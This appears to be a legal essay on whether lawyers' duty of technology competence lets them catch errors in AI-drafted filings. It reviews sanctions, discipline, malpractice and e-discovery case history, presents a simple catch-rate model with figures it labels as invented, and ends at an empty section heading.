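# Can duties of technical competence make professional users effective overseers of AI?

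## What the duty asks of a professional, and how to test whether it works

The duty of technology competence requires professionals to understand the benefits and risks of the technology they use at work. For American lawyers, it dates from 2012, when the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, added it to Comment 8 to Rule 1.1 of its Model Rules. The Model Rules bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* lists the jurisdictions that have adopted the comment.

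Many lawyers now draft with generative AI, software that writes text on request and sometimes invents court cases, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* learned in 2023. Courts and bar associations have mostly responded by telling lawyers to check the output. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) finds the same three instructions throughout the New York courts' AI rules and guidance: understand the tool, verify its output, then review and certify before filing. All three rely on the user as the safeguard. Whether users can fill that role is a practical question for doctors as much as for lawyers.

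Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool for a brief (the written argument a party gives to the judge) and signs the result. The client's case may depend on the argument, the opponent has to answer it, and the judge may rely on it. The signature protects these people from an error only if the lawyer read the faulty passage, recognized the error, and corrected it before anyone acted on it. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) describes a case where this did not happen. A patient's lawyer cited precedent that an AI tool had made up, the patient failed to get a new trial, and the appeals court ordered the lawyer to pay damages and expenses.

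### Who can punish a lawyer, and for what

A lawyer who files something false may have to answer to the court, the bar authority and the client, who apply different tests and want different things.

A court can impose a sanction, which is a penalty within the case itself. The best-known basis for sanctions in federal civil cases is Rule 11 of the *Rules of Civil Procedure*. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading, motion or other paper (a party without a lawyer signs personally). Whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The signer cannot pass this responsibility to a colleague. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) quotes a 1989 decision in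 which the Supreme Court read the signature as a statement that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment". Richmond adds that lawyers too often sign by rote.

Sincerely believing in a filing is no defence under Rule 11. The advisory committee that drafted the current version wanted to end what it called the "empty-head pure-heart" justification, and the U.S. Supreme Court holds even a client who signs to an objective standard of reasonableness. But judges are supposed to avoid hindsight and ask what was reasonable when the lawyer filed. Because the certification covers the truth of the paper only indirectly, through the lawyer's inquiry, a lawyer who inquired reasonably can file something wrong without breaking the rule.

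Rule 11 also leaves room for late correction. An opponent seeking sanctions must serve the motion and wait 21 days before filing it, and the lawyer can avoid the motion by withdrawing or correcting the paper in that time. A judge who considers sanctions without a motion gives no such grace period. For that reason, Richmond reports, some federal courts require proof of bad faith in these cases, while others keep the reasonableness standard. This split matters for AI errors because a lawyer who forgot to check has been careless but has not acted in bad faith.

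The penalty must be no harsher than deterrence requires. It can be a fine, an order to pay the other side's fees, a required course, dismissal of the case or referral to the disciplinary authorities. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a class on generative AI and set up procedures at her firm.

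Rule 11 does not cover discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over documents and information, but Rule 26(g) requires a similar certification there. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a lawyer who signs a required disclosure certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is "complete and correct". A lawyer who signs a request, response or objection certifies that it follows the rules, has no improper purpose and imposes no undue burden. If a certification breaches the rule without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction, whereas sanctions under Rule 11 are discretionary. DLA Piper's *Rule 26(g) certification means more than guide and advise* (2020) describes a California federal case in which the court sanctioned a lawyer for failing to oversee the client's own search for documents.

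Professional discipline is a separate process that puts the lawyer's licence at stake. The American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions* state that discipline is meant to protect the public and the administration of justice. They require clear and convincing evidence of misconduct, and the penalties rise from private admonition through public reprimand and suspension to disbarment, depending largely on the lawyer's state of mind and the harm done. A lawyer who negligently fails to notice that a document is false, and so injures a party, can generally expect a reprimand. Disbarment is for lawyers who meant to deceive the court and caused, or risked causing, serious harm.

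Technology competence fits awkwardly into this scheme. The ABA's standards on incompetence cover lawyers who do not understand legal doctrines or procedures, or who misjudge whether they can handle a matter, but they do not mention tools. Comment 8 is also only a comment, and Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Scope*, the introductory note to that state's ethics rules, explains that comments guide lawyers without adding obligations. A bar authority would therefore have to charge a breach of the competence rule itself and use the comment to interpret it. *Scope* also says that compliance depends first of all on understanding and voluntary effort.

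The client's remedy is a malpractice suit. Under NMOneSource's *Legal malpractice; elements*, an instruction for New Mexico juries, the client must prove on the balance of probabilities that there was a lawyer-client relationship, that the lawyer owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. Breaking the ethics rules does not by itself create such a claim, though the Nebraska note allows it as evidence that the lawyer breached the duty.

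The last element, causation, defeats many claims that look strong. In *Environmental Network Corp. v. Goodman Weiss Miller, L.L.P.* (2008), a jury had found that a law firm committed malpractice by pushing its clients into a settlement, and had awarded them about $2.4 million. The Supreme Court of Ohio, with one judge dissenting, took the malpractice as established but still set the award aside. The clients' only argument was that a full trial would have gone better, so they had to prove that they would have won it and by how much, which lawyers call the "case within a case". The court accepted that some clients suffer losses that do not depend on the merits of the original dispute. But a client whose lawyer put invented precedents into a motion that was going to fail anyway would probably recover little for losing it.

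### From the duty to a prevented error

A competence duty can prevent harm only if the user learns how the tool fails, inspects its output, recognises the error when the output is faulty, and corrects it in time.

The legal instruments cover these steps unevenly. Comment 8 addresses learning. Rule 11 addresses inspection, because a lawyer either makes an inquiry or doesn't. The 21-day period helps with correction, at least when the other side has spotted the problem. No rule can order recognition, because a lawyer whom a judge requires to read every page of a draft may still not notice an error.

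Williams argues that lawyers have almost no evidence to learn from, because nobody has measured how often and how badly particular tools fail at particular legal tasks, or how easy those failures are to detect. Even if a lawyer has used a tool many times to summarise short documents, that success is a poor guide to how it will handle long ones. Requiring lawyers to check a tool's output also does not guarantee that they will. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case from Mississippi, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

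How likely a professional is to recognize an error depends a good deal on the kind of error. An error of commission, such as a nonexistent case, a misquoted source or a misstated holding, appears in the output, so the reader has something to look up. With an error of omission, the output gives no sign that anything is missing, even if it leaves out a controlling precedent or a material fact. Williams mentions a New York judge who sees omission as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which may ignore the appellate decisions that bind the court.

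Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do, so reviewing the output cannot discharge the duty "even in principle". This is slightly too strong, because a specialist who knows the leading case will notice if it is missing without repeating the research. But the specialist is relying on knowledge of the law, which a duty to understand technology does not supply. A generalist who thoroughly understands how language models fail would know that precedents may be missing, but not which ones.

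Certification under Rule 11 mainly covers what a paper contains, but a disclosure certified under Rule 26(g) must be complete, so the signer is directly responsible for anything left out.

### The catch rate

The middle of this chain can be put into numbers. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, the share of its outputs that contain an error (one each, to keep things simple). Let *i* be the share of outputs the user inspects, and *d* the share of errors the user recognises on inspection. Assume that the user corrects every recognised error in time. Then

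catch rate = *i* × *d*

errors that remain, as a share of all outputs = *e* × (1 − *i* × *d*)

The figures below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| | *e* | *i* | *d* | Catch rate | Errors made per 1,000 outputs | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tool, careful user | 20% | 90% | 80% | 72% | 200 | 56 |
| Better tool, relaxed user | 2% | 40% | 80% | 32% | 20 | about 14 |
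| Better tool, careful user | 2% | 90% | 80% | 72% | 20 | about 6 |

Clients are better off in the second row than in the first, because 14 errors reach them instead of 56. All of that improvement came from the tool, while the human check became much weaker. The share of the tool's errors that got past the user rose from 28% for the careful user of the poor tool to 68% for the relaxed user of the better one. Anyone who looked only at the remaining errors would conclude that oversight was going well, and would miss that a user who had stayed careful could have cut those 14 errors by more than half.

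A competence duty affects *i* and *d*. It can affect *e* only by leading users to choose better tools or avoid using a tool for tasks it does badly. So if errors fall after a new model comes out, or bad filings rise while lawyers are filing ten times as much AI-drafted text, the change is not evidence of whether the duty works.

The average *d* can also hide a difference between how often the user recognises errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the poor tool's 200 errors consist of 160 errors of commission, of which the user recognises 95% on inspection, and 40 omissions, of which the user recognises 20%. The overall *d* is still 80% and the total remaining is still 56, but about 33 of those 56 are omissions. Omissions therefore make up well over half of the errors that get through, although they were only a fifth of the errors made.

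The formula has limits. It assumes that inspection is unrelated to where the errors are. A user who knows which outputs are risky and inspects those first will do better than *i* × *d*, so learning about a tool could help in this way. The formula also counts all errors equally, though a missed filing deadline is worse than a wrong page number. Finally, it leaves out correct output that the user rejects. A lawyer who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool. For this reason Williams, following research on how people work with automation, defines appropriate reliance by two rates, how often the user accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams treats the second rate as the critical one.

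### Prevention, compensation and blame

A duty on the user might prevent errors, get victims compensated, or identify someone to blame. Defenders and critics of such duties often conflate these purposes, though a duty can serve one well and the others hardly at all. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) similarly lists error correction and accountability as separate roles for people involved in automated decisions generally.

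To show prevention, one would need to compare how much professionals inspect (*i*) and how many known errors they find (*d*) between people under the duty and people not under it, or before and after it took effect. Course attendance, written policies and signed certificates do not show prevention. As Williams puts it, a certification indicates that a review occurred, but its effectiveness depends on failure rates that nobody has measured.

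Opinion is also weak evidence, as the history of Rule 11 illustrates. By 1983 the rule's drafters had concluded that the original version did not deter abuse, and they tightened it. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, later surveyed judges about the stricter version. Most thought it slightly to moderately effective at deterring groundless pleadings, about one in ten thought it very effective, and a somewhat larger group thought it ineffective. The survey recorded informed impressions, but it did not count the groundless papers that lawyers decided not to file.

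A test of compensation would compare the money that reaches the people harmed with what they lost. Sanctions are poor evidence of compensation. The committee notes to Rule 11 give the purpose as "to deter rather than to compensate", and a fine normally goes to the court. When a judge awards fees under the rule, they go to the side that asked for the sanction. To be compensated, the careless lawyer's own client usually has to sue for malpractice and overcome the causation problem that undid the Ohio verdict.

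Blame is the easiest of the three to demonstrate. It takes only orders that reliably identify a responsible person, and a system that requires a signature on every paper would nearly always provide one, even if the signers caught no errors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that failures in such arrangements are often outside the human's control, and that the law can make a scapegoat of the person nearest the machine.

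Still, blame may prevent some errors, and the case for sanctions rests on that. A lawyer who has read about colleagues being fined has a reason to open the cases before citing them. The threat should improve *i* the most, since inspecting is a choice, and *d* much less. Fear may make a lawyer read more slowly, but it won't help one who has never heard of the controlling precedent notice that the brief omits it.

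## 2002 to 2010: courts punish failures in handling electronic evidence

American courts were punishing lawyers and clients for mishandling e-discovery long before anyone filed a brief written by AI. E-discovery is the work of finding, preserving and handing over electronic documents as evidence in a lawsuit. The typical failure is an omission, in which relevant documents never reach the opponent.

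### Why e-mail was easier to lose than paper

*Attorneys, E-Discovery, and the Case for 37(G)* (Mancusi, 2022) recounts that lawyers and their clients searched paper files for evidence for decades. E-mail and desktop computers disrupted this practice in the 1990s, partly because of the volume of records. *Electronic Discovery Misconduct in Litigation* (Tew, 2007) quotes a federal rules committee's estimate that large organisations were receiving 250 to 300 million e-mails a month. The committee also noted that electronic records may make no sense when separated from the system that created them, and that computers overwrite and delete information without the operator's knowledge.

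Automatic deletion did the most damage. A paper memo stayed in a filing cabinet until someone threw it away, but a computer system that cleared old mail destroyed evidence unless the client stopped it. Companies copied their servers onto backup tapes in case of disaster, and a tape might hold the last copy of a deleted message. But someone had to restore a tape before searching it, and companies reused their tapes on a schedule, which erased them.

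Once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must impose a litigation hold, which means suspending routine deletion and telling the people who have relevant material to keep it. If the party loses or destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, a court may find spoliation. A common sanction is the adverse inference instruction, in which the judge tells the jury that it may assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible.

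### From careless searches to a duty to supervise

In *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp.* (Cabranes, 2002), the federal appeals court in New York decided how careless a party must be before a court gives that instruction. The two companies were suing each other for breach of contract, and the critical events dated from late 1998. Residential Funding hired an outside firm to extract its e-mails from backup tapes. After missing several deadlines, Residential Funding had handed over 158 messages, none of them from October to December 1998. It explained that some tapes were damaged and others held no e-mail. DeGeorge got the tapes three days before trial. Within four days its own contractor, working normal hours, had located 950,000 e-mails on the November and December tapes.

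The trial judge refused an adverse inference because she found neither bad faith nor gross negligence, and the jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million. The appeals court vacated her refusal, holding that ordinary negligence can be enough because each side should bear the risk of its own carelessness. It also doubted that Residential Funding had been reasonable in relying for months on a contractor that could not retrieve the critical messages. DeGeorge won a new hearing, but could overturn the verdict only by showing that the late e-mails had mattered to its case. That would be difficult, because of the 4,000 messages DeGeorge's contractor had printed, only 30 were relevant to its request and none seemed to damage Residential Funding.

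The next case concerned what lawyers must do themselves. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued her former employer, the bank UBS, for sex discrimination and retaliation, and said her colleagues' e-mails would prove her claims. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, the trial judge, Scheindlin (2003), ruled that UBS should have preserved certain backup tapes, some of which had gone missing. Zubulake could not show that the lost messages would have helped her, so the judge refused an adverse inference but ordered UBS to pay for questioning several employees again.

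Those interviews uncovered far more, as Scheindlin explained in another opinion in 2004. UBS's lawyers had told staff in August 2001 to keep everything relevant, and later repeated the instruction in writing. Several employees deleted e-mails anyway. Zubulake identified at least 45 deleted e-mails that UBS had recovered from other sources, but nobody could say how many were permanently lost.

The lawyers also made mistakes. They never gave the hold instruction to a senior human resources employee who was closely involved in Zubulake's dismissal. They told another employee to keep files about her but did not ask for copies. A third said she kept her files in an "archive", which the lawyers took to mean backup tapes, but it was an ordinary file on her computer. Some messages reached Zubulake 22 months after she first asked for them.

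Scheindlin spelled out in the opinion what a lawyer should do beyond announcing a hold. The lawyer has to learn the client's deletion policies and how its systems store data, which nearly always means talking to the IT staff. The lawyer should also speak directly to the main people in the dispute, collect copies of their current files, repeat the hold from time to time and store the backup tapes safely. This was in effect a duty of technology competence, eight years before Comment 8, and it was more concrete. A judge can more easily check whether a lawyer spoke to the IT staff than whether the lawyer understands the risks of technology. But Scheindlin limited the duty to reasonable steps and accepted that a lawyer who took them might still miss something.

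Scheindlin sanctioned only UBS. The jury would hear an adverse inference instruction, and the bank had to pay for more interviews and for the motion. Tew puts the eventual cost of the case to UBS at $29 million. Scheindlin thought the lawyers had acted reasonably, by the standards of the time, in directing UBS to keep its evidence, and that employees had defied them. She ended the opinion by warning that parties and their lawyers were now "fully on notice" and hoping that courts would not have to spend so much time on such disputes again.

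Technical ignorance explains only part of what went wrong at UBS. The lawyers who misunderstood "archive" needed to know that the word has more than one meaning, but one question to the employee would have cleared it up, and a checklist could have prompted them to ask it. Technical understanding would not have stopped staff who were determined to delete their email. The useful precaution against them was to take the backup tapes away before anyone could reuse them.

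### Two famous penalties and how they ended

In *Coleman v. Morgan Stanley*, Coleman's parent company accused the investment bank Morgan Stanley of helping the appliance maker Sunbeam to deceive it. The parent had sold its Coleman shares to Sunbeam and ended up with nearly worthless Sunbeam stock. K&L Gates, in *Judge Maass Grants Adverse Inference Instruction in Coleman v. Morgan Stanley*, summarises the Florida trial court's findings. Morgan Stanley had continued to overwrite e-mails once they were 12 months old, although federal securities rules required it to keep them for two years. In April 2004 the court ordered it to search its oldest full backup tapes and to certify when it had complied. The manager in charge signed the certificate in June, although his team already knew of 1,423 tapes in Brooklyn that nobody had processed.

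The court did not learn until November that the certificate was wrong. At a hearing the following February, one of the bank's outside lawyers misstated when the bank had discovered that the Brooklyn tapes might hold recoverable data. On 1 March 2005 the judge ordered an adverse inference instruction and reversed the burden of proof, so Morgan Stanley would have to prove it had not known of the fraud. Later that month, after further violations, she entered a partial default judgment, which decided part of the case against the bank without a trial.

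Tew argues that most of this misconduct had little to do with electronics and resembled deliberately not looking in the right filing cabinet. The false certificate and the bank's concealment of a searchable e-mail archive fit that description. Some of the failures in K&L Gates's summary fit it less well. The bank's software missed e-mail attachments, and a faulty date search left some messages unreviewed. The judge considered these failures negligent, not deliberate. They were discovered only because Coleman's side hired an outside firm to check the bank's work.

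The jury then awarded $604.3 million in compensation and $850 million in punitive damages, according to *The Dangers of Electronic Discovery* (Bielema and Carey, 2005), which urged companies to learn from the case. But Morgan Stanley never had to pay. *$1.58 Billion Judgment Against Morgan Stanley Reversed* (2007) reports that a Florida appeals court overturned the judgment by two votes to one, because Coleman had not proved what the Sunbeam shares would have been worth without the fraud. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the discovery sanctions were proper. *Morgan Stanley & Co. v. Coleman Holdings*, from the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, records that the court directed judgment for Morgan Stanley and that the state's supreme court declined to review the case in December 2007.

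*Qualcomm v. Broadcom*, a patent dispute between two chip makers, put the lawyers themselves at risk of professional discipline. Qualcomm's side had failed to produce some 46,000 potentially relevant e-mails and had told the court that no such e-mails existed. In January 2008 a magistrate judge in San Diego ordered Qualcomm to pay about $8.57 million. According to Willoughby and Jones's *Sanctions for E-Discovery Violations*, the judge blamed the lawyers for not instructing the client on its searches and for misrepresenting the result. She referred them to the state bar for investigation and ordered them to take part in an ethics programme that the court would create.

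Two months later the district judge upheld Qualcomm's multimillion-dollar payment but vacated the sanctions on the lawyers, because they had not been free to defend themselves using their confidential exchanges with the client. They got a new hearing at which they could. In April 2010 the magistrate judge declined to sanction any of them. She found that they had made serious mistakes and communicated badly with Qualcomm, but she did not find that they had acted in bad faith. The lawyers had been under threat of sanctions for more than two years, in the decade's best-known attempt to punish individual lawyers for an e-discovery failure.

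Scheindlin returned to the subject in January 2010 in *Pension Committee*, a suit by investors over the collapse of two hedge funds. Most e-discovery sanctions fall on defendants, but here the plaintiffs had failed to preserve their own records. Their lawyers at first asked them to collect documents without clearly telling them to stop deleting, and issued proper written holds years late. Scheindlin sanctioned all thirteen of the plaintiffs in question, although none had destroyed evidence on purpose. She treated the failure to issue a written hold as gross negligence in itself. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that automatic rule in 2012 and left judges to weigh a missing hold along with the other facts.

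### Counting sanctions

In *Sanctions for E-Discovery Violations*, Willoughby, Jones and Antine (2010) collected every written federal opinion they could find from before 2010 in which a party had sought sanctions over electronic evidence. They found 401 cases, and courts had awarded sanctions in 230 of them. The Willoughby and Jones draft of the paper gives yearly figures, which rose from 29 cases and 21 awards in 2004 to 97 cases and 46 awards in 2009.

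The draft, whose totals differ slightly, also sorts 231 awards by type of misconduct. Failure to preserve evidence was a factor in 138 of them, failure to produce it in 108, delay in 46, and the wrong file format in only four. The categories overlap because a party could fail in several ways at once. Courts dismissed the case or entered a default judgment 36 times and gave adverse jury instructions 52 times, and the largest monetary penalty was about $8.8 million. Courts never ended a case over mere negligence, and in 34 of the 36 dismissals and defaults the judge found wilful conduct.

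These figures come from opinions that judges chose to write, so they leave out motions that judges denied from the bench and don't count the lawsuits in which nothing went wrong. In *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*, Lee (2011), a researcher at the Federal Judicial Center, avoided both problems by working from court dockets, which list everything that happens in a case. He searched the dockets of civil cases filed in 19 federal districts in 2007 and 2008, excluding prisoners' cases, cases brought without a lawyer and some transferred cases. He then read the record of every case in which a search term appeared.

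Among 131,992 cases he found 209, or about 0.15%, in which someone had raised spoliation in a motion. Electronic evidence was at issue in slightly more than half. Where the motion asked for sanctions over electronic evidence and the judge ruled on it, the judge granted 20 of 58, or 34%. (One line of Lee's text misprints the total as 65.)

| | Willoughby and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | Written federal opinions | Dockets in 19 federal districts |
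| Period | Before 2010 | Cases filed in 2007 and 2008 |
| Misconduct covered | Any e-discovery violation | Loss or destruction of evidence |
| Sanctions granted | 230 of 401 (57%) | 20 of 58 on electronic evidence (34%) |
| All lawsuits in the sample | Not counted | 131,992 |

The gap between 57% and 34% is about what we would expect if judges write opinions more often when they grant sanctions motions than when they deny them. Scheindlin herself observed, in an article that Tew cites, that courts are less likely to issue a written opinion when they refuse sanctions. If judges granted 34% of motions but were two and a half times as likely to publish an opinion when they granted one, roughly 57% of published opinions would grant sanctions. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the two studies cover different years and different kinds of misconduct, and Lee warns against generalising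 from 58 rulings.

Courts awarded sanctions in 47% of the 2009 cases on the Willoughby and Jones figures, but the law firm Gibson Dunn, which included state courts, put the rate at 70%, according to the ABA Journal's *E-Discovery Sanctions Reach All-Time High for Litigants and Lawyers*. Gibson Dunn also found that the rate fell to 55% in 2010, and that fewer opinions granted sanctions than in 2009.

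Counting opinions is an even more misleading measure of how well lawyers were doing. As the count rose from 29 cases to 97, the amount of electronic evidence grew enormously and opponents learned to ask about deleted mail, so the count could have risen even if lawyers improved. Lee's denominator doesn't show whether they did, because he studied a single group of cases and could not measure a trend.

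His 0.15% figure also understates how often evidence went missing. In a 2009 survey that Lee cites, 7.7% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 5% of defendants' lawyers in cases with electronic evidence said that someone had raised a spoliation claim. Parties can't complain about losses they don't know of, many claims never become motions, and many motions never get a ruling, often because the case settles first.

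### Whether a rare penalty can change behaviour

Lee points out that even odds this low can rationally drive behaviour if the penalty is severe enough. By his own figures, this seems to depend heavily on the size of the case. Judges imposed some burden over lost electronic evidence in 23 of the 131,992 cases, or about one in 5,700. Even if every such ruling cost a party everything at stake, which exaggerates the danger, avoiding that risk would be worth only about $17 in a $100,000 dispute. In a dispute as large as *Coleman*, it would be worth about $275,000, enough to pay for considerable care with backup tapes.

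The average odds understate the risk for a party that has already lost evidence, because the chance of a sanction is nearer one in three once an opponent files a motion and a judge rules on it. Disputes over evidence are expensive even for the side that wins. Lee cites an earlier finding that each type of dispute over electronic evidence raises a party's litigation costs by about 10%. People also respond to the penalties they have heard of. Tew's article, published in January 2007, two months before the *Coleman* reversal, lists the case as having cost Morgan Stanley $1.45 billion.

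But fear of sanctions does not necessarily make people better at handling evidence. The simplest response is to keep everything, which requires no understanding of the systems involved. Mancusi describes clients doing this and later paying lawyers to sort through what they kept. The rulemakers had tried to reduce the risk of sanctions in 2006 with a new provision, later numbered Rule 37(e), that shielded parties who lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. Willoughby, Jones and Antine found that it gave little protection, and the rulemakers overhauled it in 2015. O'Brien (2015), in *Analog Solutions*, criticised their approach when it was still in draft.

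### Clients paid and lawyers mostly did not

Of the 401 cases that Willoughby, Jones and Antine collected, only 30 involved sanctions against lawyers. According to the draft, courts imposed the sanctions in 25 and deferred them in five. Even these figures overstate how many lawyers were finally punished, because the draft cites *Qualcomm* as an example of lawyers sanctioned for bad faith, although the district judge had vacated that order two years earlier. Courts seldom punished outside lawyers without also punishing the client, and usually required a pattern of misconduct. According to the ABA Journal, the lawyers typically had to pay the other side's fees and costs, in amounts from $500 to $500,000.

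Part of the explanation is that several appeals courts had held that Rule 37(c), one of the main discovery provisions, does not allow sanctions against lawyers. Willoughby and Jones found only two appellate rulings on sanctions against lawyers over electronic evidence, and both vacated the sanctions. Judges also tend to regard the evidence as the client's responsibility, as Scheindlin did in *Zubulake*. The pattern continued after 2010. Mancusi describes a 2018 Tennessee case in which a federal judge called a lawyer's advice on preserving evidence "halfhearted" and "wholly inadequate", then fined only the client.

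Penalizing the client financially makes sense if the aim is to repair the harm to the opponent, because the client controls the evidence and usually has more money than the lawyer. It improves lawyers' competence only if clients respond by demanding better work or changing lawyers. A large bank can do that, but someone involved in a single lawsuit may not know that the lawyer was at fault.

Training was plentiful. Willoughby and Jones describe "seemingly daily continuing legal education courses", along with weekly webcasts and many blogs, but add that the technical issues were often beyond both lawyers and their clients. Awards of sanctions more than doubled between 2004 and 2009, so Scheindlin's 2004 hope that clear guidance would make these disputes rarer had not come true by 2009. The increase doesn't prove that the courses failed, since things might have gone worse without them, and nobody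 compared lawyers who had taken them with lawyers who had not.

Most of the lawyers were punished for conduct that a course on technology would not have prevented. In 19 of the 30 cases, the court found recklessness, intent or bad faith, such as defying orders or repeatedly misleading the judge about a search. In the four cases of simple negligence, the lawyers already had the documents and failed to hand them over on time. Ignorance of how a client's systems worked is clearer in the seven cases of gross negligence, in which lawyers failed to order a litigation hold or accepted a client's word that its search was complete. These figures include only failures that a judge learned about. An honest lawyer whose search missed half of the relevant e-mails would usually not appear in them, because the opponent could not know that the other half existed.

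## 2012 to 2022: ethics rules add technology, and training follows

It was mostly litigators who learned from the e-discovery rulings, one lawsuit at a time. In August 2012 the ABA's House of Delegates, which votes on its policies, addressed the whole profession by amending a comment to Model Rule 1.1. The comment already advised lawyers to keep up with changes in the law and in legal practice, and the delegates added the words "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

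### Why the drafters called it a clarification

The phrase came from the Commission on Ethics 20/20, which the ABA set up in 2009 to study how technology and globalisation were changing legal work. Rosenof (2022), in *The Fate of Comment 8*, recounts that the commission left technology out of its May 2011 draft and added it in the next one, that September. Some lawyers objected that the commission gave no guidance on how much they had to know. According to Johnson (2020), in *Navigating Technology Competence in Transactional Practice*, the commission added the word "relevant" between February and August 2012, and its records contain no explanation of what the technology has to be relevant to.

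The commission was deliberately vague. Perlman, its chief reporter, writes in *The Twenty-First Century Lawyer's Evolving Ethical Duty of Competence* that its members expected the necessary skills to change with the technology, and that nobody could predict what lawyers would need in later decades. As an example of a minimum, the commission wrote that a lawyer in 2012 would have difficulty working competently without knowing how to use email or create an electronic document.

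In its report, quoted in the Massachusetts Bar Association's *With New ABA Ethics Rule, There's No More Hiding from Technology*, the commission also wrote that the amendment "does not impose any new obligations on lawyers" and was meant as a reminder. It reasoned that lawyers who must keep up with changes in practice must already keep up with the technology that causes them. Some courts had acted on the same idea. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Missouri held that lawyers must make reasonable efforts to look up jurors' past lawsuits in the state's online records before trial.

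Comment 8 is also worded more weakly than the rule it explains. Under Rule 1.1 a lawyer "shall" provide competent representation, while under Comment 8 a lawyer "should" keep up with technology. Rosenof interprets "should" as a recommendation from the ABA. Maute (2014), in *Facing 21st Century Realities*, notes that authorities can in any case discipline a lawyer only for breaking the text of a rule, not a comment.

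The ABA put technology competence in a comment, though it could have put it in the text of a rule. In the same package of amendments, it added Rule 1.6(c), which requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to keep outsiders from accessing client information. Johnson could not find the commission's reasons for treating competence differently, but its minutes and reports discuss the security of client data far more than whether lawyers can use their tools well.

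### Forty states, with variations

Delaware adopted the comment first, in January 2013. According to LawNext's list, at least 21 states had adopted it by the end of 2015, including New York, Ohio and Massachusetts. Florida followed in 2016 and Texas in 2019, and California and Hawaii brought the total to 40 in 2021. The District of Columbia joined in April 2025, and Puerto Rico approved its version two months later, effective January 2026.

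The total of 40 includes some weak forms of adoption. In New York, the state bar association issued the comments, but the courts did not enact them. Johnson lists Minnesota, New Hampshire and Wisconsin as other states that publish the comments without endorsing them. New Hampshire's ethics committee also warned that the comment could be read as assuming more time and money than many lawyers have. It asked lawyers only to keep reasonably abreast of benefits and risks that are easy to discover. West Virginia strengthened the comment by changing "should" to "must".

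Ten states have not adopted the comment. New Jersey's supreme court declined to adopt it in April 2025, days before the District of Columbia accepted a version with its own wording, according to LawNext's *D.C. Adopts Duty of Technology Competence for Lawyers* (2025). A District committee had earlier opposed the change because it did not want to single out one skill. Lawyers in those ten states may have the duty anyway, if the commission was right that it was always part of Rule 1.1. A North Dakota judge cited Comment 8 in a 2014 case about overlooked audio on a video DVD, before the state had adopted the comment, according to Above the Law's *This Week In Legal Tech*.

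### What competence means when someone spells it out

The most detailed early account of the duty came from California, six years before the state adopted the comment. In *Formal Opinion No. 2015-193* (2015), the State Bar of California's ethics committee imagined a lawyer who knows little about e-discovery defending a company against its chief competitor. Under pressure from an annoyed judge, he lets a contractor chosen by the other side search his client's network, using keywords he has agreed to without understanding how much they will bring up. He assumes the client's IT department will handle the details. When the results arrive, he saves them without looking, because the chief executive has told him he already has everything on paper.

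Weeks later the competitor accuses the client of destroying evidence. The lawyer can't open the search results. He finally hires an expert, who finds that the client's computers had been deleting potentially relevant files on their normal schedule. The search had also given the competitor access to privileged material and secret details of an upcoming product.

The committee then listed what a lawyer handling e-discovery should be able to do, alone or with competent help:

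- assess at the outset what e-discovery the case will involve
- have the right electronic records preserved
- understand the client's systems and how they store data
- advise the client on ways to collect and preserve it
- identify the people who hold relevant material
- negotiate a discovery plan with the other side
- search the data
- collect it without damaging its integrity
- hand over what is relevant and not privileged, in a suitable format

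A lawyer who lacks these skills has three choices: learn them before the work is due, bring in a technical consultant or a competent colleague, or decline the case.

The second choice matters most for catching errors, because it can add knowledge the lawyer lacks. In the committee's story, the expert says an IT professional with litigation experience would probably have noticed that the search was too broad. But a lawyer who hires an expert must still supervise the work. The committee expected the lawyer to explain the legal issues to everyone involved, stay engaged throughout and run tests before releasing any data. Someone with little technical knowledge can do part of this. The lawyer in the story would have found his client's secrets if he had opened a sample of the search results, although he would not have learned which files the client had already deleted.

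Like Scheindlin's steps in *Zubulake*, the list is much more concrete than "benefits and risks". The committee could be this specific because courts had been handling disputes about e-discovery for over a decade. Nobody could have written a similar list for generative AI in 2012, and the ABA did not issue its guidance on that subject, Formal Opinion 512, until 2024. This is the best argument for Perlman's vague wording, which covered new tools without an amendment. Rosenof replies that lawyers cannot fulfil a duty if they don't know what it entails. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that a general duty tends to be least informative when a tool is new and its users know least about how it fails.

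State ethics committees filled in some details, mainly about storing client data in the cloud, meaning on another company's computers. Johnson found that 21 states had issued opinions on this, and all of them allowed it, often with conditions. Since 2012, committees had issued 13 such opinions, and fewer than half as many on every other kind of technology. The opinions Johnson reviewed did not discuss the software lawyers use to produce their documents.

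### Ignorance as an excuse

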